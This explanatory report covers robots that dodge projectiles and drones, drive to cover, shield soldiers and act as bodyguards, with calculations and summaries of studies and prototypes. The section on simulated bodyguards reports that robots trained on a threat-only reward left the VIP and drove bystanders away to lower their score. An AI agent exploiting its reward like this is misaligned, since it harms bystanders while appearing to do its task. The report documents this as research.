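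In a simulator, the program can fail without breaking anything. *REBot* trained with 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once. Training began with an obstacle that suddenly appeared near the robot and stayed still, and later used moving obstacles. The software also randomly varied friction, body weight and sensor errors so that the network wouldn't depend on one exact set of conditions. This narrows the gap between simulator and reality but doesn't close it. *REBot* attributes part of the real robot's lower success to motors that responded differently from the simulated ones, delays in carrying out commands, and floors with varying grip.

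### Switching between ordinary avoidance and a fast dodge

A robot shouldn't leap aside for every person who walks past, so AWARE reacts in two stages. Its avoidance software activates when an object is less than 3 metres away and the relative speed exceeds 0.5 metres per second. A network then sets a direction and speed based on how quickly the gap is closing, and passes the command to one of two specialised networks. One handles gentle movements, with accelerations up to 1.5 metres per second squared. The other was trained for violent starts of up to 5.5 metres per second squared forwards and 3 sideways, and for hard braking afterwards.

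Training rewarded a successful dodge with 5 points and deducted 10 for a collision. It also penalized moving when the object was standing still or would have missed, and this penalty grew with the square of the commanded speed. The penalty for a collision was still much larger than the penalty for an unnecessary step, so training favored moving in uncertain cases.

The 3-metre threshold suits kicks and thrown boxes. Against a drone at 25 metres per second, it would leave the robot 0.12 seconds to react. AWARE's simulated success stayed between 72 and 76 per cent when both thresholds changed by up to 20 per cent, but a robot facing drones would need a distance threshold many times larger, or one based on time.

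*APREBot* (Xu, Sima and colleagues, 2025) builds on REBot and replaces the sharp switch with a gradual one. The software calculates a threat level that rises as the object gets closer and approaches faster. At a low level the robot backs away, at a high level it jumps, crouches or sidesteps, and in between it mixes the two commands. The robot retreated slowly from an approaching person but dodged abruptly when someone poked at it with a stick. When the team replaced the threat level with a fixed rule based on the time to collision, the robot reacted later and its success rate fell from 79 to 73 per cent.

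After the dodge, the robot has to regain its balance. REBot switches to a separate recovery network if the body tilts too far, the joints move too fast or the trunk drops too low. In the simulations of *Humanoid Dodgeball*, recovery took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, and the robot would still be stumbling if a second attack came in that time.

### What the real robots achieved

In *BARE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried dodging with less movement. Their two-legged robot estimates which part of its body the object will hit and picks a suitable movement from a library of human ones, such as lifting a leg or pulling in an arm. In successful simulated dodges, its body shifted by only about 15 centimetres. In *Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision*, Tian, An and colleagues (2026) gave the same model of robot a single ordinary camera on its torso.

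| Study | Robot | Attacks | What located the object | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REBot* | Four-legged Go2 | Ball on a rod, thrown ball, kicks; speeds not given | Motion capture | 56%; number of trials not given |
| AWARE | M20, with wheels on its legs | Thrown boxes, stick, kicks; speeds not given | Motion capture | 71% of 75 trials |
| *Humanoid Dodgeball* | Two-legged PM01 | Balls at 3–10 m/s | Motion capture | 73% of 30 trials |
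| Li and colleagues | Two-legged G1 | Ball on a rod, kicks, fists, thrown discs; speeds not given | Motion capture | 57%; number of trials not given |
| Xu and colleagues | Four-legged Go2 | People, balls, sticks; speeds not given | Laser scanner and depth camera on the robot | 79% over 50 trials |
| Yang and colleagues | Two-legged G1 | Balls thrown by hand from the front; speeds not given | Depth camera on the robot | 95% of 20 throws |
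| Tian and colleagues | Two-legged G1 | Thrown balls | One ordinary camera on the robot | Over 85% in more than 15 throws |

The first four systems relied on external motion capture. REBot and BARE used objects fitted with markers, which an attacker won't provide. The 71 per cent for AWARE therefore measures how well the robot moves when an outside system has already done most of the sensing.

The last three studies show that a robot can do without this help. In Xu and colleagues' system, a laser scanner scans in all directions, and the robot turns towards the most threatening object to measure it more precisely with its camera. When the robot did not turn, its success rate fell from 79 to 70 per cent, mainly because of attacks from behind and from the side.

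Yang and colleagues have the highest score but the easiest conditions. The balls came from the front, and a person first had to click on the ball in the camera picture so the software could track it. If the software loses the ball, the network receives an empty picture and the robot stays put. This keeps the robot from dodging balls that aren't there, but it also means that some real ones hit it.

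*Humanoid Dodgeball*, which presents a competing method, retrained Yang's method and tested it in simulation with balls coming from all directions at up to 15 metres per second. Given the exact position of every ball, Yang's method dodged 37 per cent of those that allowed 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. The competing method dodged 65 per cent under the same conditions.

There were also too few trials for a reliable ranking. With 19 successes in 20 throws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 per cent. For 22 in 30, the range is about 54 to 88 per cent.

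The amount of warning makes a clearer difference. Four of the teams reported how often the simulated robot succeeded for different times until impact:

| System | Shortest warning | Medium warning | Longer warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REBot* | 5% (0.1–0.5 s) | 65% (0.5–1.5 s) | 81% (1.5–4 s) |
| AWARE | 29% (0–1 s) | 93% (1–2 s) | 97% (2–3 s) |
| *Humanoid Dodgeball*, PM01 robot | 8% (under 0.4 s) | 56% (0.4–0.8 s) | 94% (0.8–1.2 s) |
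| Li and colleagues | 12% (0.1–0.5 s) | 53% (0.5–1.5 s) | 83% (1.5–3 s) |

Robots with very different bodies rarely dodge successfully when they have less than about half a second, but commonly do when they have more than one second. This fits the simple calculation, in which moving half a metre takes 0.58 seconds and moving a whole metre takes 0.82. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated their camera-based system. It dodged at least 98 per cent of balls launched from 5 metres away at 6 metres per second, which take about 0.83 seconds to arrive. It dodged between 33 and 41 per cent of balls launched from 2.5 metres away at 10 metres per second, which take 0.25 seconds.

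The failures on real robots support the same conclusion. In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, the ball hit the robot six times and the robot fell twice. Most of the hits were from balls aimed at the torso at more than 8 metres per second. The robot had started to dodge but ran out of time. In another case, it stepped aside from a ball rolling along the floor and touched it with the moving foot.

### Why a thrown box is not gunfire

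A ball thrown at 10 metres per second from 4.3 metres away takes as long to arrive as the rifle bullet from 300 metres. The bullet would still be harder for the dodging robots to avoid, because they depend on tracking the object through the air and correcting their movement as it approaches. A controller that runs 50 times a second receives a new position every 0.02 seconds. In that time, the ball moves 20 centimetres and the bullet 14 metres.

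An ordinary camera can't follow the bullet, and radar detects it so late that the robot has time for only three or four control steps and can move less than a centimetre. The muzzle flash is visible earlier but doesn't reveal the bullet's path, which these networks need as input.

The laboratory tests resemble a drone attack more closely, since a drone is large and slow enough to follow. But a drone flying at 25 metres per second is two and a half times as fast as the fastest real ball in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, and it can change course. The networks were trained on objects that flew on a fixed path, so nothing in their training encouraged the late, deceptive movement that might fool a pilot. Tian and colleagues state that their tests do not establish that the robot can avoid arbitrary projectiles. Their software estimates a ball's distance from its apparent size and its approximate real size,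 so a drone of unknown size would throw the estimate off.

A narrow miss also counts as a success in the tests, but it may not save a robot from an FPV drone. The 19 successful dodges in Yang and colleagues left between 5 centimetres and 1.7 metres beyond a small safety margin around the robot. An FPV drone usually carries explosives, which can wreck a robot from a short distance if they go off when the drone hits the ground. Lifting a leg out of the way, as BARE does, would be of little use against such a drone.

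The test robots also have little in common with a loaded supply vehicle. Most started from a standstill on a firm floor. In one simulated test, AWARE was already moving when it had to dodge, but at only 0.2 metres per second. With 0.75 seconds of warning, it succeeded in 72.5 per cent of 40 attempts. Yang and colleagues leave dodging while walking to future work, and Li and colleagues have not yet tried uneven ground.

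### Driving to cover

The robot can drive out of the shooter's sight instead of trying to avoid a particular shot. This takes several seconds, but it protects against all the shots that follow. A robot looking for cover needs the shooter's approximate position and a map of its surroundings, while a dodging robot needs the object's path.

The map divides the ground into small squares and records the height of whatever stands on each one. For every square within reach, the software draws a straight line from the shooter's estimated position to the height of the robot's body on that square. If a wall or a bank rises above that line, the square is hidden. The software discards hidden areas that the robot can't fit into or drive to, and compares the routes to the rest.

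The nearest cover isn't always the best, because the robot may be in full view all the way there. A simple score for each route is

cost = T + λ × E

where T is the total driving time, E is the part of it spent in the shooter's view, and λ sets how much worse a second in view is than a second of mere driving. The robot takes the route with the lowest cost.

Suppose a wall stands 10 metres away across open ground, and a ditch lies 20 metres away behind a hedge bank that hides the robot after the first 4 metres. The robot accelerates at 3 metres per second squared to a top speed of 3 metres per second. It reaches the wall in 3.8 seconds and is in view the whole way. Reaching the ditch takes 7.2 seconds, but the robot is in view for only 1.8 of them. The robot chooses the ditch if λ is above about 1.7. Under aimed fire, where only the time in view matters, λ should be much higher. A lower value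 makes sense if the robot is carrying a casualty who needs a doctor quickly, or if a second attacker may be near, because a long detour then has its own risks.

The result is only as good as the estimate of the shooter's position. If the direction may be wrong by 15 degrees either way, as DARPA allowed for Boomerang, the wall has to hide the robot from that whole range. For a robot one metre wide whose rear end is two metres behind the wall, the wall must be about 2.1 metres wide. With an error of 2.5 degrees, 1.2 metres is enough. Parking closer to the wall reduces the width needed. The software can also calculate the robot's exposure to many possible shooter positions and take an average weighted by likelihood. This favours ditches and corners, which protect from several sides.

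A height map doesn't show what things are made of. In a laser scan, a hedge may look like as good cover as a brick wall, but a bullet will pass through the hedge. The robot therefore needs a way to recognise materials, or a map on which someone has already marked solid cover.

Backing away does not protect a robot from rifle fire. A robot that reverses directly away from a rifle stays in the line of fire, and a few metres make no difference to the bullet. Xu and colleagues' robot backs away when a person approaches slowly, which works against someone on foot because distance makes contact less likely.

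A wall on one side offers little protection against a drone, because the pilot can fly around or over it. The robot needs overhead cover, such as a culvert, a building or dense trees. With three seconds left it can drive 7.5 metres, so it can reach cover in time only if it already keeps close to it. A route planner could therefore favour roads where overhead cover is never more than a few seconds away.

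### Dodging drones in Ukraine

The filmed dodges from Ukraine are the nearest thing to a combat test. In both cases that Censor.NET reported, a human operator was driving. *UGV operator from 25th Brigade evades Russian FPV drone attack* adds that the Russian drone had been waiting in ambush. Such ambushes leave much less time to react. A drone that takes off 20 metres away and accelerates at 10 metres per second squared arrives in two seconds, and the operator may not notice it before it moves.

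Centrum.cz's account of a robot skidding on clay out of a drone's path probably describes the same video from the 25th Brigade, so the two articles should not be counted as two successes. Military units also choose what to publish, and the Censor.NET report doesn't mention how many robots the brigade lost to similar attacks. Without that number, the success rate could be 5 per cent or 80 per cent.

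The operator's delay makes a high success rate unlikely against a fast drone. Suppose the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator needs 0.3 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back. In those 0.6 seconds, a drone at 25 metres per second flies 15 metres. A skilled driver can make up for some of this delay by anticipating the attack and keeping the robot moving. On-board software would save much more time. Tian and colleagues trained their robot to cope with camera delays of 30 to 50 milliseconds, in which the drone would fly about a metre.

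Even so, neither dodge involved such software, and Centrum.cz found no self-dodging system in combat use. The seven laboratory studies don't show one either, since they tested small legged robots against balls, boxes, sticks, kicks and people. Nothing in the published footage suggests that an army has such a system, though one could be keeping it secret.

Other defences need less time than a dodge, or none. A net or metal cage around the robot is always in place, and may catch a drone or set off its explosives away from the robot's vital parts. It needs no sensor or operator, but it adds weight, can snag on branches, and may not stop the explosion.

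A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. A jammer that runs continuously needs no warning either. But it has no effect on a drone steered through an optical fibre, and it may disrupt the robot's own radio link unless that link uses a different frequency from the one being jammed. Cutting the drone's link in the last half second may be too late, because a drone already heading for the robot can hit it without further steering.

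A gun can stop any kind of drone, and the robot Droid reportedly used one to do so, but the robot has to find the drone, aim and hit a small target in the same few seconds it would have for dodging. Shooting and dodging can also interfere with each other, because it is hard to aim a gun from a robot that is swerving sharply.

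## How can a robot shield a person?

To shield a person, a robot has to move its armour into the line of fire and keep it there, whereas a dodging robot can leave that line in either direction. If the shielding robot misjudges the direction of the attack or the person's position, it can leave the person exposed.

Suppose the shield stands at distance d from the person and faces the direction from which the robot expects fire. If the real direction differs by an angle θ, the line of fire crosses the shield off-centre by

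shift = d × tan θ

The shield still covers the person as long as the shift is no more than half the difference between the shield's width w and the person's width b. The largest tolerable error is therefore

θ = arctan((w − b) / 2d)

A shield 1.5 metres wide leaves 50 centimetres to spare on each side of a person half a metre wide. If the shield is 2 metres from the person, the robot's estimate of the direction of fire can be off by about 14 degrees and the shield will still cover them. At 5 metres, it can be off by about 6 degrees.

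| Distance from shield to person | Tolerated direction error | Same, if the robot also misjudges the person's position by 20 cm | Shield width needed for an error of 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 27° | 17° | 1.0 m |
| 2 m | 14° | 9° | 1.6 m |
| 3 m | 9° | 6° | 2.1 m |
| 5 m | 6° | 3° | 3.2 m |

DARPA allowed the Boomerang gunshot detector an error of 15 degrees. With that much error, a 1.5-metre shield has to be within about 1.9 metres of the person to cover them.

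The robot also needs the direction from the person to the shooter, but its microphones measure the direction from the robot. If the person stands 5 metres to one side, the two directions differ by about 2 degrees when the shooter is 150 metres away, but by more than 9 degrees at 30 metres. The robot can correct for this only if it knows the shooter's distance, which is hard to estimate from a single position. The problem is worst between buildings, where shooters are often close and echoes also disturb the measurement.

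The shield also has to be tall enough to block shots from above. Suppose someone fires from a window 10 metres above the ground and 30 metres away. To cover the head of a standing person 1.8 metres tall, a shield 2 metres in front has to be about 2.35 metres high. If the person kneels half a metre behind the shield, with their head 1.2 metres above the ground, 1.35 metres is enough. A casualty lying down needs armour that reaches the ground, because bullets can pass under a vehicle.

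In all these calculations, a shield works better close to the person, but a heavy machine that close can also hit the person it is protecting.

### Several attackers and moving people

At 2 metres from the person, the 1.5-metre shield covers an arc of about 28 degrees. To block two attackers standing 60 degrees apart, the flat shield must be within about 0.9 metres of the person, and slightly closer in practice because it faces each attacker at a slant. If the attackers stand on opposite sides, the robot has to choose which one to block, unless a second robot covers the other side or the armour folds around the person.

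Movement by the protected person is harder to handle than movement by a distant attacker. When the person moves sideways at speed v and the attacker stands at distance R, the shield has to move at

v × (R − d) / R

With an attacker 100 metres away and a shield 2 metres from the person, that is 98 per cent of the person's own speed. If the attacker moves sideways at speed u instead, the shield only has to move at

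u × d / R

At the same distances, a shield has to move at 10 centimetres per second to keep up with an attacker running at 5 metres per second. It has to move much faster to block a drone, because a drone comes close. If the drone crosses at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from the person, a shield 2 metres from the person has to move at 4 metres per second to stay between them.

Even a fast robot follows with some delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the shield lags 30 centimetres behind a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, which uses up more than half of the 50 centimetres to spare. If the person runs at 4 metres per second, the lag is 80 centimetres, and part of the body is exposed even if the robot knows the direction of fire exactly. Anyone using the shield has to move predictably, which is difficult under fire.

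Getting into position also takes time. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, with a top speed of 3 metres per second, needs about 2.7 seconds to drive 5 metres and stop. An automatic rifle firing 600 rounds a minute can fire more than 25 rounds in that time. A tracked robot that first has to turn 90 degrees may need another second.

There are two ways to shorten the delay. The robot can stay beside the person, on the side where an attack is most likely, so that it only has to open its panels. It can also stay where it is while people run to it, as in the first Colorado scene. Casualties who cannot move need the robot to come to them, so in the second Colorado scene the vehicle has to drive to the casualty.

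### How much the armour weighs

A shield 1.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, made of hardened steel about 6.5 millimetres thick, would weigh about 138 kilograms without its frame or motors. Steel of this type and thickness stops many common rifle bullets and weighs about 51 kilograms per square metre.

Suppose a 200-kilogram robot can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Adding the steel shield cuts this to about 1.8, so the robot takes 1.06 seconds instead of 0.82 to cover the first metre. A 900-kilogram vehicle with the same acceleration before the shield is added would still accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared with it and cover the first metre in 0.88 seconds.

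A tall shield can also tip the robot over. If the centre of gravity is 90 centimetres above the ground and 30 centimetres behind the front axle, the robot tips forward when it brakes harder than about 3.3 metres per second squared. A longer vehicle can brake harder without tipping, but it needs more space to turn.

Lighter materials would help, and a robot can use some that a soldier cannot wear. In a study for the US Army, the think tank CNAS (2018) explains that body armour must stop a bullet without bulging into the wearer. A shield on a robot can bulge without hurting anyone, so it could be made of more flexible, lighter or transparent materials. The bulge needs little space compared with the distances in the table, so people could still shelter close behind the shield.

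Michael Strano, a chemical engineer at MIT who worked with the Army on this idea, told AFCEA that armour in a soldier's surroundings could be useful even if it only made projectiles less effective. Such armour would be lighter, but soldiers would have to know what it can stop. Otherwise, they could take cover from rifle fire behind a sheet that stops fragments but not bullets.

### The Army laboratory's work

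The Army Research Laboratory's project on a squad with a shield-carrying robot, which Gibson described in 2014, was called CLASP (Co-Located Assets for Soldier Protection). It was meant only to protect soldiers, at a time when the military used uncrewed machines mainly for surveillance and attack. Gibson wrote that the Army was about to give soldiers prototype technologies such as protective robots, but Walsh's estimate in the same article was more cautious, at 10 to 20 years.

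The next project, Robotic Augmented Soldier Protection (RASP), produced hardware. Soldiers already carried so much armour that more would slow them down, so the laboratory wanted machines to carry the extra protection. According to AFCEA, the first device was to be an ordinary-looking trailer pulled by a small uncrewed vehicle. It would carry water, batteries or rations and turn into a shield in a fight. Walsh also imagined a robot that brought a wounded soldier a bulletproof blanket with medical sensors or a blood-clotting agent.

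The laboratory was fitting a commercial all-terrain vehicle with colour and infrared cameras, laser scanners and satellite navigation. These sensors help a vehicle navigate, but AFCEA does not list a shot detector among them.

Baechle and colleagues presented the results in 2017. The project by then included three physical devices and one simulated scenario.

| System | Protection | What operated it |
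|---|---|---|
| Trailer for an all-terrain vehicle | Lid with transparent armour and polyethylene, a tough lightweight plastic | A person, by remote control |
| PackBot, a small tracked robot | Polyethylene armour, developed with the company 3M Ceradyne | A person, by remote control |
| Commercial drone | Kevlar fabric that it could unroll and drop | A person, by remote control |
| Vehicle that drives in front of a squad | Shield that opens when the system finds a threat | The system itself, in a simulated scenario |

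Only the last system in the table reacts to an attack, and it was the one the laboratory had not built. Baechle and colleagues suggested pairing the trailer with a shot sensor, but they also suggested using the trailer for "bounding", in which some soldiers run to the next position while others cover them. For bounding, the trailer could raise its armour in a dangerous area before anyone fired, so it would not need to detect a shot.

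The team also tested a Kevlar felt, which stopped a small standard test fragment at 40 per cent less weight than woven Kevlar. This is useful evidence for protection against fragments from an explosion, but not against rifle fire.

### Where does the 35 per cent come from?

Baechle and colleagues report that casualties fell by 35 per cent in a simulation, which they list under an experiment with the Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence. In the scenario, aircraft and vehicles look for threats, a robot drives in front of the soldiers and opens its shield, and a protected soldier defeats the attacker.

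They do not give the method, and no public study behind the figure is known. It is therefore unclear how many soldiers and attackers took part, which weapons they used, how often the team ran the simulation, what the squad did without the robot, and how accurate and fast the simulated robot was. If the robot always found the attacker and arrived at once, 35 per cent could be far too optimistic for a real machine.

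A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on such assumptions:

reduction = A × C × S

Here A is the share of casualties that would normally occur after the shield is in place, C is the chance that the robot has put it in the right place, and S is the share of otherwise harmful shots that a correctly placed shield stops. If A is 60 per cent, C is 75 per cent and S is 80 per cent, casualties fall by 36 per cent. If the robot places the shield correctly only half the time, they fall by 24 per cent. A slower but almost perfect shield, with A at 40 per cent and both C and S at 95 per cent, also reduces casualties by 36 per cent, so the published number could come from either kind of shield.

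The simulated benefit might not come from shielding alone. If the protected soldiers defeat the attacker sooner, they prevent later casualties throughout the squad. The benefit would then depend partly on their shooting, and it would not apply to a medic and a casualty who only need cover.

### What CNAS proposed

A year after the RASP slides, the think tank CNAS suggested that robots could move between soldiers and likely threats without waiting for an order, as Secret Service agents do. It linked the idea to an existing Army vehicle, the Squad Mission Equipment Transport (SMET), which can carry up to about 900 kilograms. The steel shield in the earlier example would use about 15 per cent of that capacity. Some SMET designs included transparent shields that soldiers could fire from behind.

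CNAS described demonstrations of the vehicle, but no test in which it shielded anyone automatically. CNAS also named several obstacles. Potholes and foliage were difficult for the sensors of the time, and SMET's self-driving equipment cost more than the vehicle itself. Small robots depended on batteries, which were improving slowly.

Engine noise is a particular problem for a robot meant to stay near the squad. In experiments with SMET, soldiers had to leave the robot one kilometre from their objective so the enemy would not hear it. Its armour would therefore have been out of reach when they were most likely to meet the enemy. CNAS suggested a hybrid drive that could run quietly on batteries for the final approach.

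### The Colorado prototype

The University of Colorado's half-scale prototype is the clearest example of hardware that performs every step from detection to opening a shield by itself. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, finds the chosen colours in the webcam picture, then turns the armour and opens the panels. The students could also use it to control each movement manually.

The metal panels have a 10-degree bend to deflect bullets. When open, they are meant to give soldiers 240 degrees of cover, but this can apply only to people between the side panels. Anyone standing further back than the panels' outer edges gets less than 180 degrees of cover.

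For people inside that space, direction errors matter much less with the wraparound shape than with a flat shield. A 15-degree error shifts the open side but still leaves armour between the soldiers and the attacker. But the soldiers have to reach the vehicle and fit behind it. It has room for only two or three, so the rest of a squad would need other cover.

The demonstration shows that inexpensive parts can make a robot turn and open its armour in response to a visual signal, without a person giving the command. The students report no reaction time, error rate or firing tests on the panels. A person can hold the coloured object steadily in front of the camera, whereas a gunshot gives the sensor only a brief signal and the shooter may be out of sight.

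The prototype also rotated on a fixed stand, so driving between a casualty and the enemy remained an idea, as did the steps this requires, such as finding the casualty and stopping at the right distance.

A full-sized battlefield version would need much stronger motors to turn as quickly as the prototype. If every dimension doubles, the mass rises eightfold and the moment of inertia (the resistance to turning) rises 32-fold. Even if the panels keep their thickness and only their length and height double, their moment of inertia rises about 16-fold.

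### Simulated bodyguards

*The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2019) examines where robots should stand before an attack begins. In its simulation, three robots accompany a VIP through a shopping mall while 10 bystanders walk between 12 points that represent shops. The robots try to keep anyone from assaulting the VIP and, like the dodging robots, learn by trial and error.

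The score they learn from goes back to a threat measure that Bhatia, Solmaz, Turgut and Bölöni introduced in 2016. For each bystander, the threat is

threat = exp(−A × D / B)

where D is the distance to the VIP, and A and B set how quickly the threat falls with distance. It is 1 when a bystander touches the VIP and approaches zero further away. The combined threat from all bystanders is

1 − (1 − T₁) × (1 − T₂) × … × (1 − Tₖ)

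where T₁ to Tₖ are their individual threats. Suppose A/B is 1 per metre. A bystander 1 metre away then poses a threat of 0.37, one at 2 metres a threat of 0.14, and together they pose a threat of 0.45. The formula treats these numbers as independent probabilities, although attackers may work together.

This measure suits an assault with a fist or a knife, where the attacker has to come close, but not gunfire, because someone with a rifle 100 metres away would count as almost no threat. It also ignores what people are doing, so a child standing next to the VIP scores higher than an armed man 5 metres away.

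How the researchers turned this measure into a reward made a large difference. Sheikh and Bölöni (2018), in *Designing a Multi-Objective Reward Function for Creating Teams of Robotic Bodyguards*, compared four versions:

| Reward | What costs the robots points |
|---|---|
| Threat only | The combined threat, from 0 to 1 point per step |
| Binary threat | 1 point if there is any threat, and 1 point for being too close to the VIP or too far away |
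| Composite | The combined threat, and 1 point for being too close to the VIP or too far away |
| Communication penalty | The same as the composite reward, and a small amount for every message to the other robots |

With the threat-only reward, the robots left the VIP and began what the researchers called "attacking" the crowd. The reward depends only on how far the bystanders are from the VIP, so a robot can lower the threat directly by driving people away. It gets no reward for standing between a bystander and the VIP unless that keeps the bystander away.

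The distance penalty largely removed this incentive. A robot outside the permitted zone loses 1 point at every step, which is as much as the highest possible threat, so it has little to gain from chasing people. The robots surrounded the VIP instead. But the formula doesn't penalise pushing a bystander who comes inside the zone, so a designer who wants to protect bystanders would have to add a separate penalty.

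In the 2018 tests, which used ten bystanders, the threat was lowest when the robots were trained using the reward with the communication penalty. The messages were symbols without a fixed meaning, so the robots had to learn how to use them. The researchers suggest that penalizing messages better captured the cooperative nature of the task.

In the mall simulation, the robots trained for 10,000 runs of 25 steps each. Each robot had its own control network, and a network used only in training scored each robot's action together with the others' actions. After training, the robots moved with the VIP and gathered on the sides where bystanders were closest. Sheikh and Bölöni report that this training method worked better than training each robot without information about the others' actions, but they give no figures for the difference.

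### Learned behaviour and hand-written rules

In *Emergence of Scenario-Appropriate Collaborative Behaviors for Teams of Robotic Bodyguards* (2019), Sheikh and Bölöni then asked whether robots trained in one place could work in another. Four robots guarded a VIP in four scenarios. In the first three, bystanders walked between random points, visited shops in a mall or moved along a street in a loose crowd. In the fourth, called "pie in the face", one unruly bystander broke through a line at a red-carpet event to approach the VIP.

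The table gives the average threat that remained over 100 runs. Lower numbers are better.

| Tested on | Trained on random points | Trained on mall | Trained on street | Trained on pie in the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 1.39 | 3.49 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Mall | 1.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| Street | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.64 |
| Pie in the face | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In each test scenario, the robots trained on that scenario left the least threat to the person they were shielding. Robots trained on the scenario with a single unruly bystander did worst in the other scenarios, and in the street scenario they left more than eight times as much threat as robots trained there. They had probably learned to deal with one obvious attacker and had little experience of a moving crowd.

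However, robots trained with random movements did fairly well everywhere. In the mall, they left only about 15 per cent more threat than the specialists. Varied training may therefore solve much of the problem. A robot that had practised only against a rifle shot from the front would be a poor choice for a squad that might also face drones or several shooters.

Sheikh and Bölöni's solution was to train one set of robots on all four scenarios and tell them which one they were in. These robots left less threat on average than the specialists and than "quadrant load balancing", a set of hand-written rules from Bhatia and colleagues that distributes the robots among the four quarters around the VIP. The comparison supports learning over those particular rules, but it does not rule out better rules. In the real world, something would also have to recognise the scenario and tell the robots.

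The simulations leave out most of the physical problem. The people and robots are discs on a flat surface, and the robots receive the exact positions of the five nearest bystanders. The score measures closeness to the VIP instead of injuries. The simulated robots do not have to stop a punch or a bullet, and their weight does not endanger anyone.

Still, the bodyguards are already near the right place when an attack begins, so unlike a robot that waits for a shot, they don't need 2.7 seconds to drive there. A squad's robot could do the same by staying between the soldiers and a window or tree line where a shooter might be. It would have to assess places as well as people, because a list of nearby bystanders would not include a hidden shooter.

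### An armoured humanoid for the US Army

In September 2026, the US Army chose Alex, an armoured humanoid robot, as one of five winners of the xTechHumanoid competition. Alex comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that the Army highlighted Alex's ballistic protection and its "hybrid autonomy", which combines AI with human control.

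The armour appears to protect the robot itself. In one planned use, described in GSMinfo's *Армія США обрала робота Alex для дослідження небезпечних місій*, Alex would go to a dangerous building, open the door and examine the rooms before people enter. The robot would protect soldiers by taking their place, so it would not need to find the line between a shooter and a person.

The Army has not said what kind of bullet or fragment the armour can stop. Teknófilo's *El Ejército de EE. UU. apuesta por Alex, un robot humanoide* summarises the published specifications, which cover the basic platform but not an armoured version on a mission. Alex is 1.79 metres tall, weighs 85 kilograms, walks at 1.5 metres per second or more and can carry at least 15 kilograms continuously.

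Fifteen kilograms of the steel in the earlier example would cover about 0.3 square metres, roughly a tenth of the full shield. Centrum.cz's *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* lists somewhat higher carrying capacities for other humanoids, with makers' figures of 20 kilograms for Figure 03 and 30 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Even 30 kilograms of steel would cover only about 0.6 square metres. Lighter armour would allow a larger shield, but wheeled or tracked vehicles have a clear advantage for this job.

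A humanoid without a separate shield can protect a person only with its body. If it is as wide as the person behind it, the formula at the start of the section gives a tolerated direction error of zero. Any error would expose part of the person, though the robot could still stop some bullets.

In May 2026, IHMC demonstrated Alex to the Office of Naval Research in Maryland, where the robot walked outdoors over gravel, slippery surfaces and uneven pavement without external power or a safety line, according to Centrum.cz. That mobility matters for a robot that has to keep up with soldiers, but the demonstration did not test whether Alex could shield anyone.

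The competition was also an early step, an assessment of what humanoid technology could contribute to future operations (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). The Army offered $75,000 for a complete humanoid and up to $1.25 million in total for possible follow-on contracts, according to the rules in its *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. It has not announced a purchase of Alex for regular units or a date for its use there.

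### Unitree's bodyguard robot

On 21 October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree published a video advertising the H2-X Kung Fu Legend Guardian, a humanoid that it says will "serve and guard you". Asianet Newsable's *Unitree H2-X Humanoid Robot Can Do Kung Fu, Flip in the Air* describes a scene in which the robot moves between a woman and someone with a weapon. CNAS had proposed the same movement to shield soldiers.

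According to Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'*, the robot lifts the front of a car off a dummy and gets a pedestrian out of the way of another car, but both rescues were staged with props. In another staged scene, a child dummy lands hard on the pavement when the robot dives in to save it.

In the video, the robot jumps from a four-metre platform and dents a car, which is good evidence that it is strong and agile but little evidence that it can guard anyone. Landymore (2026) notes in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* that it is unclear whether the robot acted by itself, followed a stored routine or had a remote operator. A stored routine would need no threat detector, because the actors and the robot could start on cue.

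Unitree has not said whether the H2-X can recognise a threat by itself or how it would respond in an unplanned situation, according to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026). A month earlier, the company announced an AI model that it says lets humanoids spar by themselves, with punches, blocks and dodges. In sparring, a known opponent attacks the robot, but a robot bodyguard has to notice an attack on somebody else and tell an attacker from a friend running up for a hug.

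The advertised endurance of about eight hours also refers to standing. That would suit a robot guarding a door, but Unitree has published no figure for walking beside a client or for repeated fast movements. It has not announced a price or a sales date. In *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot*, TechRadar treats the video as a technology demonstration and doubts that the robot could pass the safety certification needed for sale as a bodyguard.

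Unitree warns people to stay at least 2 to 3 metres away while the robot is in action. This makes close protection difficult, because the farther the robot is from the client, the faster it has to move to stay between the client and an attacker. If an attacker 4 metres from the client runs sideways at 4 metres per second, a robot 1 metre from the client has to move at 1 metre per second. At 3 metres, it has to move at 3 metres per second, twice the walking speed that IHMC gives for Alex.

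## How often would the robot react wrongly, and can an enemy make it do so?

Suppose an army leaves a robot's automatic reaction switched on for 1,000 hours, and enemies attack twice in that time. Suppose also that the detector recognises 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once every 50 hours. On average, the robot would react to 1.9 real attacks and 20 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its reactions would be to real attacks.

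In general, the share of reactions that answer a real attack is

share = p × a / (p × a + f)

where p is the chance of detecting an attack, a is the number of attacks per hour (the base rate) and f is the number of false alarms per hour. When attacks are rare, f dominates the result even if the detector is good.

The detector in this example is good. If it classifies each second of sound as "attack" or "no attack", it mistakes only 20 quiet seconds for attacks in 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds. A detector that classified 99.9 per cent of quiet seconds correctly would raise about 3,600 false alarms in the same time, or one every 17 minutes.

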